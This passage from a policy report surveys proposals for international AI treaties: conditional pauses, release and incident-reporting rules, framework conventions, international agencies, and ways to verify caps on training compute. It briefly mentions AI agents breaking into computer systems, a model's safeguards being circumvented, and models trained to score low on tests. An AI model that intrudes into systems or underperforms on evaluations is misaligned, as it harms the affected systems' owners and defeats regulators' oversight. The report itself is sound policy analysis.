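- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing.

Wagman's brake differs from the conditional AI safety treaty mainly in that it could respond to a trend before any single model failed a test. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that compliance makes sense. But she gives no numbers, and some signs are easier to observe than others. A rival might notice a surge in computing use from outside, whereas attempts to manipulate evaluations would show up mainly in a company's own records.

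A treaty could slow AI development without pausing it completely. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the United States set thresholds for dangerous levels of automated AI research and encourage developers who cross one to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Countries would find this easier to accept as a treaty obligation than a halt, but companies could also fake compliance more easily, by relabeling other research as safety work.

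### Rules for models that already exist

A treaty could regulate both whether a developer may create a model and what happens to the model afterwards. It could include rules on deployment even if governments could not agree on training.

Release is the most familiar stage to regulate. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a process for developers to give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The White House has kept the criteria secret, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. That same month, a government order made Anthropic withdraw two models. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, but the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Public access to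 one of the models returned after 18 days. If a treaty let governments block releases without agreed criteria or specific reasons, other parties could not easily tell a safety decision from a trade restriction.

Publishing a model's weights needs a stricter rule than selling access to it, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Theft has much the same effect, since a thief can remove the safety filters and train the model further. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights from American companies. If so, a treaty should require a check of each developer's security before training begins, because a release rule cannot protect stolen weights.

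Release rules also don't cover what developers do with models internally, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for American regulation, would require developers to report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated AI research, and to disclose material changes within four business days.

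Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a waiting period in an essay of 30 November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

A waiting period would suit a treaty because the parties would need to agree only on which models counted and when the wait began, not on how dangerous a model was. Monitoring internal use would still be difficult, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that some AI agreements would need major investment in new verification equipment. A country that accepted the wait alone would also lose ground to its rivals. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months,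 so a 90-day delay could use up to half of a six-month lead.

Incident reporting is less costly, and Germany and Singapore proposed it at the UN in September, along with mandatory testing, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Scholefield and colleagues would require companies to report harm and let citizens report it too. The EU's rules show why the definition of an incident matters. Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the term "serious incident" may exclude incidents without physical damage, although the European Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches. A treaty that copied the narrower reading might not require companies to report AI agents breaking into computer systems.

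### What would trigger a pause

Arms control treaties have mostly tied their duties to things that inspectors can count or measure:

- New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.
- For certain industrial chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to declare a plant starts at 30 tonnes a year, and inspections start at 200 tonnes.
- Since 1974, a group of nuclear suppliers has kept a "trigger list" of equipment that members export only if the buyer accepts international safeguards on its use.
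- The London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 unless Japan and the other naval powers accepted it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose.

Measurements can cause disputes too, even when both sides are trying to measure the same physical quantity. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons. During the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while seismologists disagreed about how to convert ground shaking into explosive yield. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on inspections and on-site measurements for larger tests.

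The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match for AI capabilities. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same material can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. The convention has no inspectors. Josephine Schwab, who studies trigger mechanisms in weapons agreements made since 1963, says AI cannot be physically inspected well enough.

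Compute is the part of AI that comes closest to being countable, as warheads are. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and connections between devices as things inspectors could examine. Tests of what a model can do are harder to agree on, because two governments could test the same model in good faith and get different results. Different prompts can change a score substantially, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to look for the prompts that produce the highest one.

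Even a carefully run test leaves statistical uncertainty. Suppose a treaty required a pause when a model could complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, and a model completed 47 of 100 sampled tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 37 to 57 percent, so the result would not show whether the model had reached the threshold. Evaluators would need about 2,400 independent tasks to narrow the margin of error to plus or minus two percentage points.

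Even a precise test score might be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions is different from helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts with the practical work. Such a trial could take months, and developers might release several models in that time.

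Companies have not settled on a common standard either. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* notes that Meta's framework requires safeguards only when a model has every capability needed for a given threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic may act when it has only some of them. The same model could therefore trigger a pause at one company but not at another.

Governments would also have to decide who may see the tests. Developers can train models to do well or badly on published questions, but if each government keeps its own tests secret, other governments have no reason to trust the results. De Mooy suggests that American officials publish a compute or capability threshold for review but keep the detailed tests classified. A treaty could copy this arrangement, although the United States and China would need to develop at least some of the secret tests together.

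If the two governments disagreed about a test result, the treaty's default rule would determine whether training continued. If training stopped until both approved, China could hold up an American model by disputing its tests. If training continued until both agreed to stop it, either government could block a pause on its own developers. The first rule is safer, but Washington would be very unlikely to accept it.

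### Whether the conditions would survive negotiation

Critics of conditional treaties can argue that governments will weaken the conditions until no important project fails them. A low cap is easy to recognise, but negotiators can hide a weak condition in a phrase like "unacceptable risk" or in the details of a test. Wiblin describes a similar danger in Congress, where supporters of AI rules might be able to win enough votes to override a presidential veto only by weakening the rules until they were of little use.

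In the commitment they signed at the White House in September 2026, leading AI companies accepted checks but did not agree to an outside decision that could stop them. The commitment requires internal controls and an external auditor, but the companies choose the auditor, and the text does not specify when the government may intervene, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

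Supporters reply that a conditional treaty is easier to sign than a ban, because governments don't first have to agree on how large the risk is. A government that thinks the danger is small can expect its developers to pass the tests and carry on, while one that thinks it is large can expect the treaty to stop developers in time. This is the best argument for a conditional treaty, because disagreement about the risk is a large part of what blocks a ban.

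But the disagreement would return when a model failed a test. The government that had expected never to pause would then have to stop a project it still considered safe and that was perhaps worth billions of dollars. The parties could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on the tests, the length of the first pause and who could end it. However, settling more beforehand would make the treaty harder to sign, which would reduce its advantage over a ban. Even a weak version might be hard to sign while Trump opposes global regulation.

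A conditional treaty is of little use if a warning comes before anyone can act on it. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake when it matters (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). In the LessWrong discussion *New report*, a commenter on the MIRI draft suggests that its governing body could start with the ban and relax the rules once developers produced credible safety cases. The United States and China would still have to agree to stop development first.

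## Framework conventions and international agencies

Governments that cannot yet agree on a cap, or on what should trigger a pause, can sign a framework convention and leave those questions for later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a 2024 chapter by Villalobos and Maas on how such a treaty could work for AI, identifies three parts that the initial text normally has. It states the treaty's objectives. It gives the parties vague but binding duties, such as taking "measures" towards those objectives. It also creates a secretariat and a conference of the parties, where member states meet regularly to review progress and negotiate further agreements.

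Those further agreements, usually called protocols, set the detailed limits. Each protocol is a separate treaty that needs its own ratifications, and usually only members of the convention can join it. A state can therefore belong to the convention and attend its meetings without ever accepting a limit.

### Ozone and climate

In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It obliged them to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures", but it did not require them to cut the use of any chemical. Some governments had wanted to adopt a protocol on CFCs, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, alongside the convention. The conference instead asked for talks on a protocol, with 1987 as the target. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

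States adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989. It required industrial countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a phase-out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority of the parties can tighten the cuts on chemicals the protocol already covers, if that majority includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The change then binds every party without a new ratification. An AI treaty could let its conference of the parties lower a compute threshold the same way, though the United States and China would probably want a veto.

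The UN climate convention also started quickly. Negotiators finished it in 15 months, and more than 150 states signed it at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. They agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not specify how much warming was dangerous. In 1995 they gave themselves two years to write a protocol with binding targets, and they met that deadline in Kyoto. But the Kyoto Protocol set targets only for industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it. It entered into force in 2005, eleven years after the convention did. The Paris Agreement, which lets each country choose its own target, entered into force in 2016. The parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so they still decide by consensus. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent above their 1990 level.

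The climate timetable seems closer to the norm. Villalobos and Maas found similar gaps under the biodiversity convention, whose two protocols entered into force ten and twenty-one years after it did.

Montreal differed from Kyoto in having the support of the main producers. Deadlines don't explain the difference, since negotiators met them in both cases. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, endorsed international limits in 1986, and substitutes were within reach. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no substitute to sell, and governments expect much more from AI than they did from CFCs.

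### The CIGI draft

The most detailed proposal for a framework convention on AI comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a convention aimed at sharing the benefits of AI, reducing global risks, and making decisions about AI in a way the whole world can accept as legitimate. It sketches nine possible protocols, on subjects from military AI to the distribution of income from AI, and suggests starting with one on public safety and security.

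Under that protocol, each state would prevent anyone under its control from developing or using AI that posed an unacceptable risk to the world. It would also enforce common standards and cooperate with verification. The rules for a model would depend on which of four tiers it fell into:

- If the global risk is negligible, states can regulate the model or not, as they like.
- If the risk is manageable, everyone who develops or uses the model needs a licence. National authorities can issue it, but they must follow common standards, such as outside safety tests and protection of the weights from hackers.
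- If the risk is tolerable, only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the model.
- If the risk is unacceptable, nobody may develop it until better safeguards exist.

The draft does not assign numbers to any of these tiers. A political council would set the risk thresholds, and a scientific commission would estimate how risky each type of model was. Where scientists disagreed, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have regulators use the most cautious estimate in a reasonable range. This puts the burden of proof on developers, whereas the conditional AI safety treaty does not settle who bears it.

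The same text could therefore produce very different policies. If AI advances slowly and safety research goes well, almost every model would stay in the first two tiers. If AI advances quickly and nobody can reliably control it, the most advanced models would move to the joint laboratory, which would itself refrain from training the most powerful ones. Governments that disagree about the risk could all sign such a protocol, but they would not know whether they were accepting a licensing scheme or something close to a ban.

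Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt both the convention and its first protocol as soon as possible. A core group of states could start the protocol, though it would eventually have to apply to everyone. If governments waited to sign the convention until the protocol was ready, they would lose most of the speed that makes a framework attractive.

### Singapore's proposal

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that it was too late to call for a halt, because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He said governments should instead "explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards.

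He asked for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene when a system behaves unexpectedly. He also wanted countries to develop comparable tests and report serious incidents quickly across borders, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. A new institution might take on some functions of the IAEA, which carries out inspections, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards. He did not ask for a limit on training.

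Balakrishnan was raising the idea of a treaty more than proposing one. He told reporters after the speech that it was too early to conclude whether a convention was necessary, CNA reported. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made a similar call for a common legal framework in his own UN speech.

A month later, at an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a smaller step: a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The scheme could include near misses that companies need not report under existing rules. Wong said he preferred this to "an elaborate new international architecture from the outset", though he left room for a wider framework later.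 The pilot could start within months and would test the definitions that a notification convention would need.

Other reactions in the UN have been mixed. In November Guterres asked governments to develop his proposed framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Two days later a General Assembly committee voted only 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The United States and the European Union had objected to the draft, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Several EU members had signed the September Call, so objecting to this draft did not necessarily mean opposing international rules. Still, a UN convention would need a much broader majority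 than the draft received.

### Whether the protocols would follow

The argument for accepting vague duties first is that states may otherwise fail to agree on a common treaty. Villalobos and Maas feared in 2024 that the United States and its allies would write one set of AI rules, mostly about model safety, while China and countries of the Global South wrote another, with more emphasis on sharing benefits. A framework convention could cover both subjects and leave the details to separate protocols. They also think uncertainty is a reason to settle the details later, because a detailed text drafted in a hurry might lock in the wrong rules for decades.

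The argument against framework conventions is that they leave the underlying disagreement unresolved. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that needing a framework convention is a sign of political stalemate, so negotiating its protocols will also be slow and difficult. Some governments may also do no more than the convention's vague duties require. The convention could then make AI look regulated and draw attention away from better proposals.

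Limits on frontier AI negotiated this way could easily come too late. Climate talks opened in February 1991, and the first protocol with limits took effect fourteen years later. If AI talks opened in December 2026 and followed the same timetable, the first limits would take effect in December 2040, seven years later than on the ozone timetable.

Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would contain detailed duties and verification on points where states already agree, and vague duties elsewhere. It would also list the protocols that parties had to negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and offer economic rewards for compliance, such as access to markets or to the benefits of AI. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste is one such hybrid, with detailed rules on shipments but liability left to a protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, but it had still not entered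 into force 25 years later.

The hybrid depends on states agreeing about something important. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as evidence that they do, but a government can vote for those words without accepting any particular ban. One of the red lines they suggest would prohibit highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies now sell agents that work on a task for hours, so that ban would affect their main business. A duty to negotiate also doesn't oblige states to agree. Nuclear powers have had a treaty obligation to negotiate on disarmament since 1970, and they still have nuclear weapons.

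Some supporters of an AI treaty want governments to agree first on a goal, such as preventing anyone from building superintelligence until they are sure it is safe, and then work out which chips to track and where to set the threshold. They compare this to trade talks, which begin with a shared wish for more trade. Each government has industries it wants to protect, and it learns what the others will accept only by bargaining with them. By this reasoning, nobody can know yet that Washington or Beijing would refuse an AI treaty, because neither has received an offer with real concessions.

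This is a good reason to start talking before the technical questions are settled, but a shared goal has not always been enough. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons. The American plan, which Bernard Baruch presented at the UN, would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI agreement that offered countries access to chips in exchange for limits on AI development would face the same dispute over who moves first.

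The goal also has to be precise enough to rule something out. The climate convention's aim of avoiding "dangerous" interference ruled out very little until governments added temperature goals in Paris 23 years later. A goal of "safe and inclusive" AI could also rule out very little. Governments would find it harder to agree that nobody will train a model beyond a set limit, but that promise would be much harder to evade.

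### How long international institutions took to create

A convention could also create institutions that start work while states are still negotiating protocols. The proposals are mostly modelled on existing bodies, which took between eighteen months and twenty-two years to set up.

| Type | Model | Idea launched | Formally established | First substantial work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953 | July 1957 | First inspection, 1962 |
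| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | May 1987 | November 1988 | First report, August 1990 |
| Standards body | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | November 1944 | April 1947 | Provisional body at work from August 1945 |
| Joint laboratory | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | December 1949 | September 1954 | First accelerator, 1957 |
| Joint laboratory | ITER, the international fusion reactor | November 1985 | October 2007 | Reactor still under construction |

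### An atomic energy agency for AI

In the CIGI draft, an agency would write the standards for licensing developers and computing providers. It would accredit the national bodies that issued licences, do their work in countries that had none, and monitor whether states complied. It would check before a large training run that the developer had a licence, and before deployment that the required tests had taken place. To do this, it would need the right to demand declarations, enter data centres and see company records, and it would need a body to report violations to. The agency would recommend penalties, but the council would decide on them.

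*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an agency with weaker powers, which would not license every model. It would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their own regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It could do most of this without inspection rights, which would make it much easier to set up but leave it dependent on what companies and governments chose to tell it.

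The IAEA began closer to the milder version. After the Baruch Plan failed, President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and countries that took its help accepted checks on how they used it. Its powers became broad only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, more than sixteen years after Eisenhower's proposal. The treaty obliged members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under inspection. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared, but the agency's board did not approve a protocol giving inspectors wider access until 1997.

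The nuclear analogy is useful in some ways. Inspectors could track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. The IAEA also shows what level of security is realistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that governments need chips on which tampering leaves traces, as it does on the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. The agency's history also suggests that governments will accept checks in return for technology. An AI agency could offer poorer countries computing power or access to models on similar terms.

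The analogy between AI and nuclear safeguards fails in two ways. The IAEA can keep using eight kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark because the amount needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Models can also be copied, so securing a stolen one, unlike securing stolen plutonium, does nothing about the other copies.

The third difference is who has to accept inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted the five recognised nuclear powers, which is largely why they could agree on it. A frontier AI agency that exempted the United States and China would be inspecting countries that do little frontier development. Ansari describes a proposal by Belfield to pair an AI agency with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The pairing makes sense because the IAEA got its broad powers from that treaty,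 but the agreement, unlike the treaty, would have to subject the leading countries to inspection.

The tools for monitoring and controlling AI under a treaty are not ready. Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods and found that those a treaty needs most, such as meters built into chips, are among the least developed.

### Scientific panels and standards bodies

A scientific panel is the quickest of these institutions to create, and the UN already has one for AI. CIGI's commission would have a harder job, because it would estimate the risk of each type of model and so influence who could train it. The IPCC has no comparable role in decisions about individual projects, such as whether a power station may open. Its full assessments take five to seven years and draw mostly on published research, and governments approve the summary line by line. An AI commission would have to revise its estimates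 within weeks of a new model, using test results that companies keep private. It would therefore need a right to see those results and freedom from line-by-line approval, neither of which the IPCC has.

A standards body would settle how to count training compute, how to run a dangerous-capability test and how well a developer must protect its weights. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called in October for minimum testing standards similar to those in accounting, and for certified independent auditors, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. But standards do not restrain anyone on their own. The International Telecommunication Union's technical recommendations are mostly voluntary, and companies follow them because telephones that cannot connect are useless. A developer gains no such benefit from a safety test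 that delays its product.

Civil aviation, Wong's example, is a better precedent. ICAO's council can adopt a safety standard by a two-thirds vote, and countries that do not follow it must notify the organisation. ICAO also audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It can't ground a plane, but the United States can stop airlines from adding American routes if their home country supervises them poorly. An AI standards body could work similarly, with members refusing to admit models from countries that did not enforce the tests. This would affect deployment more than training, since the restrictions would not reach a model that a company used only in its home country.

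At the same conference as Gill, White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross rejected the idea of turning cybersecurity over to slow international institutions. He was not talking about AI standards, but his remark suggests how the US government might respond to a body that could vote against it.

### A joint laboratory

The laboratory in CIGI's draft would be the only one allowed to train models above the licensing limit. The council would authorise each project if the expected benefits justified it. The laboratory's monopoly would remove the pressure on rival companies and countries to cut corners, because they could no longer race to build such models. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar arrangement, the Multinational AGI Consortium. By contrast, the plan that Bengio co-wrote for countries to pool their resources would not stop others from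 building the same models.

CERN is the usual model for an international AI laboratory, but it has no monopoly on research in its field. Its members kept their own laboratories, its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, and its creation took no market away from any company. An AI laboratory with a monopoly would have to keep its most important results secret, and every major power would have to shut down its own frontier projects. In that respect it would resemble the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, which was never created.

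ITER is a better test of whether rivals can share a large project, because its members include the United States, China and Russia. Gorbachev and Reagan backed the idea in 1985, and the members signed the agreement 21 years later, after a long dispute over whether to build the reactor in France or Japan. Fusion was never urgent, so governments might agree on an AI laboratory faster. They could take over existing data centres instead of building new ones, but they would have to buy out or nationalise some of the world's most valuable companies.

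Even a successful laboratory would be dangerous because it would concentrate the most powerful models in one institution. A theft or loss of control there would be worse than at any one of several competing companies, and whoever dominated its council would have enormous power. CIGI's draft calls for globally representative decisions but does not specify how many votes each country would have.

### Starting without everyone

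Several international bodies began without a treaty, or without one open to every country. Two UN agencies set up the IPCC by their own decisions. In 1989 the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering, and it issued its first forty recommendations nine months later. Germany and its partners founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in January 2009 with 75 signatories. Its statute took effect eighteen months later, and China joined after that.

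Chesterman and Hall want an AI agency to start the same way. Committed states, scientific institutions and willing companies would begin the work, using the testing methods that the network of national AI institutes is already developing. They would start without waiting for the United States and China, though both would be indispensable in the long run. Chesterman and Hall name Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states among the countries that could lead.

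The Financial Action Task Force puts pressure even on countries that never joined, because banks treat countries on its blacklist as risky. Its founders controlled the main financial centres. A coalition on AI could also use a blacklist, but without the United States and China it would control much less of the world's AI computing capacity, so its blacklist would have less effect.

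## How limits on training could be verified

Before an agency could blacklist a country, it would need evidence that the country had broken the rules. Governments would also want a way to get such evidence about their rivals before they accepted a cap or a licensing scheme. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would have to establish how many AI chips exist, where they are, what they have been running, and whether anyone has a hidden stock.

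Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, turn these questions into a series of checks. Their report is a working paper from the American research institute RAND and has not gone through peer review. Owners first declare their chips and what they used them for. Inspectors then check that:

- operators really did the work they declared;
- the declared work followed the rules;
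- declared sites did no other large-scale work;
- no large sites are missing from the declarations.

If all four statements are true, nobody can have committed a large violation. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so strengthening the others would help little. Suppose inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a false declaration but a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site. A careful cheat would build a hidden site, and inspectors would catch it only about 30 percent of the time.

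### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors should track chips more than buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to hold AI chips, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. The chips come from fewer than 20 factories.

Inspectors would use production records to count AI chips. Factories, packaging plants and memory makers would report their output, and inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Only three companies make the specialised memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could check the reported number of chips against memory deliveries. This method would work much better for new chips than for the millions that companies sold before anyone tracked them.

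A chip registry, like the one in MIRI's draft, would also record where chips are located. This would give inspectors a list to check, but the list would contain only what owners declare.

Public information already shows who owns part of the world's stock of frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI counts 20.2 million of these chips and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of all the chips, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more tracing.

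Governments with access to sales records and data centres should do better than that. The table shows what could remain hidden if they still missed a small share of the stock. It treats every chip as an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and assumes one party has all the missing chips and can run them together.

| Share of stock missed | Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
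|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1,010,000 | 41 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1 percent | 202,000 | 3.4 hours | 34 hours | 143 days |
| 0.1 percent | 20,200 | 34 hours | 14 days | 3.9 years |
| 0.01 percent | 2,020 | 14 days | 143 days | 39 years |

By the same calculation, to ensure that a hidden stock would need at least a year to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, governments could miss at most about 79,000 of the 20 million chips, or 0.4 percent. For the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft, they could miss only 79, or four in every million. Counting chips scattered around the world to within 0.4 percent is ambitious but conceivable, while accuracy to four in a million is unlikely.

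This is a worst case, because most missing chips would probably be broken, misreported or scattered among many owners, and anyone who wanted to use them together would need a building, power, cooling and staff. Chip accounting therefore sets an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, but inspectors need other methods to judge whether any have been.

### Finding undeclared sites

Analysts can search satellite images for large data centres without the host country's consent, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large chillers or cooling towers, although the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

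This clue disappears at smaller sizes. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 has no distinctive features visible from outside. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single small test, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Satellite images also rarely show whether a data centre contains AI chips or ordinary servers.

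Electricity records could help narrow the search. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, so inspectors could ask utilities for a list of customers with large, constant loads. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could plausibly investigate them one by one, but between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. A government hiding a site could also refuse to hand over the records.

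These detection limits apply only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. How much this matters depends on the cap, since 10,000 H100s would take years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only days to reach 10²⁴. Satellites and power records could therefore help a lot to enforce a high cap, but they could easily miss a violation of a low one.

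### A year at one declared data centre

If a treaty capped training at 10²⁵ FLOP, a company's declared data centre with 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could reach the cap in less than six days, or 1.6 percent of a year. To rule out a forbidden run from usage records alone, inspectors would have to account for more than 98 percent of the site's chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) over a year.

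**Counting and sealing.** In January, inspectors compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. They then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. If 500 of the declared chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only 50 are missing, the inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

Inspectors install cameras and seals that show signs of tampering, and they monitor the doors through which equipment enters and leaves. The START nuclear treaty provided for similar monitoring at factory gates. Scher and Thiergart judge that governments could start physical inspections within a year, because the methods need hardly any new technology. However, a camera can show that a chip is still in its rack, but not what the chip is computing.

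**Limiting the connections.** To train one model on thousands of chips, a developer has to send huge amounts of data between them. Each group of chips calculates corrections to the model's parameters from different text, and the groups then combine their corrections. When a finished model answers users, the groups exchange almost nothing with each other and only need to receive and send text.

Scher and Thiergart compare how much data chips must send during training and when answering users. Their example is Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, running on hypothetical "pods" of 128 H100 chips. During training, at two bytes per parameter, each pod has to send about 810 gigabytes of corrections every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. They estimate that a pod answering users needs at most 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

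Developers can reduce the training traffic by compressing the corrections and sharing them less often. Scher and Thiergart assume that these techniques together could cut the traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes a second. They therefore suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second between pods, which is enough for text but would make such a training run about 100 times slower. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing the model or its code.

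Under the limit, loading Llama onto a pod would take 75 days, so inspectors would have to allow supervised periods of faster connection. Models that produce images or video might not work within the limit at all. The limit would also be much less useful if developers found ways to train with far less communication, or if most of the computation in training went to generating text for the model to learn from.

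The limit works better with higher caps on training compute. A pod of 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP on its own, so inspectors under this treaty could largely stop worrying about isolated pods. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, a pod could exceed it in less than eight months.

Suppose the company puts 38,400 chips into 300 such pods to serve customers and keeps the other 11,600 connected for permitted training. The connected chips would need 25 days to reach the cap, so inspectors now have to account for about 93 percent of those chips' time. They no longer need to examine every job in the pods.

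**Measuring the work.** For the remaining chips, meters record power use and other physical signals, which show how many hours each chip was active. Inspectors compare this with the operations the company declared. This comparison is difficult because the same chip can do very different amounts of useful work in an hour. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of a chip's peak, depending on the job and how well engineers have set it up. Even within one training run, Meta's for Llama 3, speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

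A small error in this estimate could cause a false alarm. The 11,600 chips run for about 102 million chip-hours in a year. Suppose the company honestly declares all its work, which ran at 40 percent of peak, but inspectors believe a competent operator would have reached 45 percent. They would calculate that the declared work needed only 90 million chip-hours. The unexplained 11 million would be enough for a run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the cap. To avoid this false alarm, the inspectors' estimate would have to be within about three percentage points of the true figure.

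Chips also repeat some calculations during training because this can be more efficient than storing the results. A company might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chip suit treaties that can tolerate fairly large errors.

Letting inspectors briefly read the code could make the measurements more useful. They would record the power pattern of an approved job while confirming what it was, then compare later readings with that pattern. The company would have to show its code again only if the readings changed substantially.

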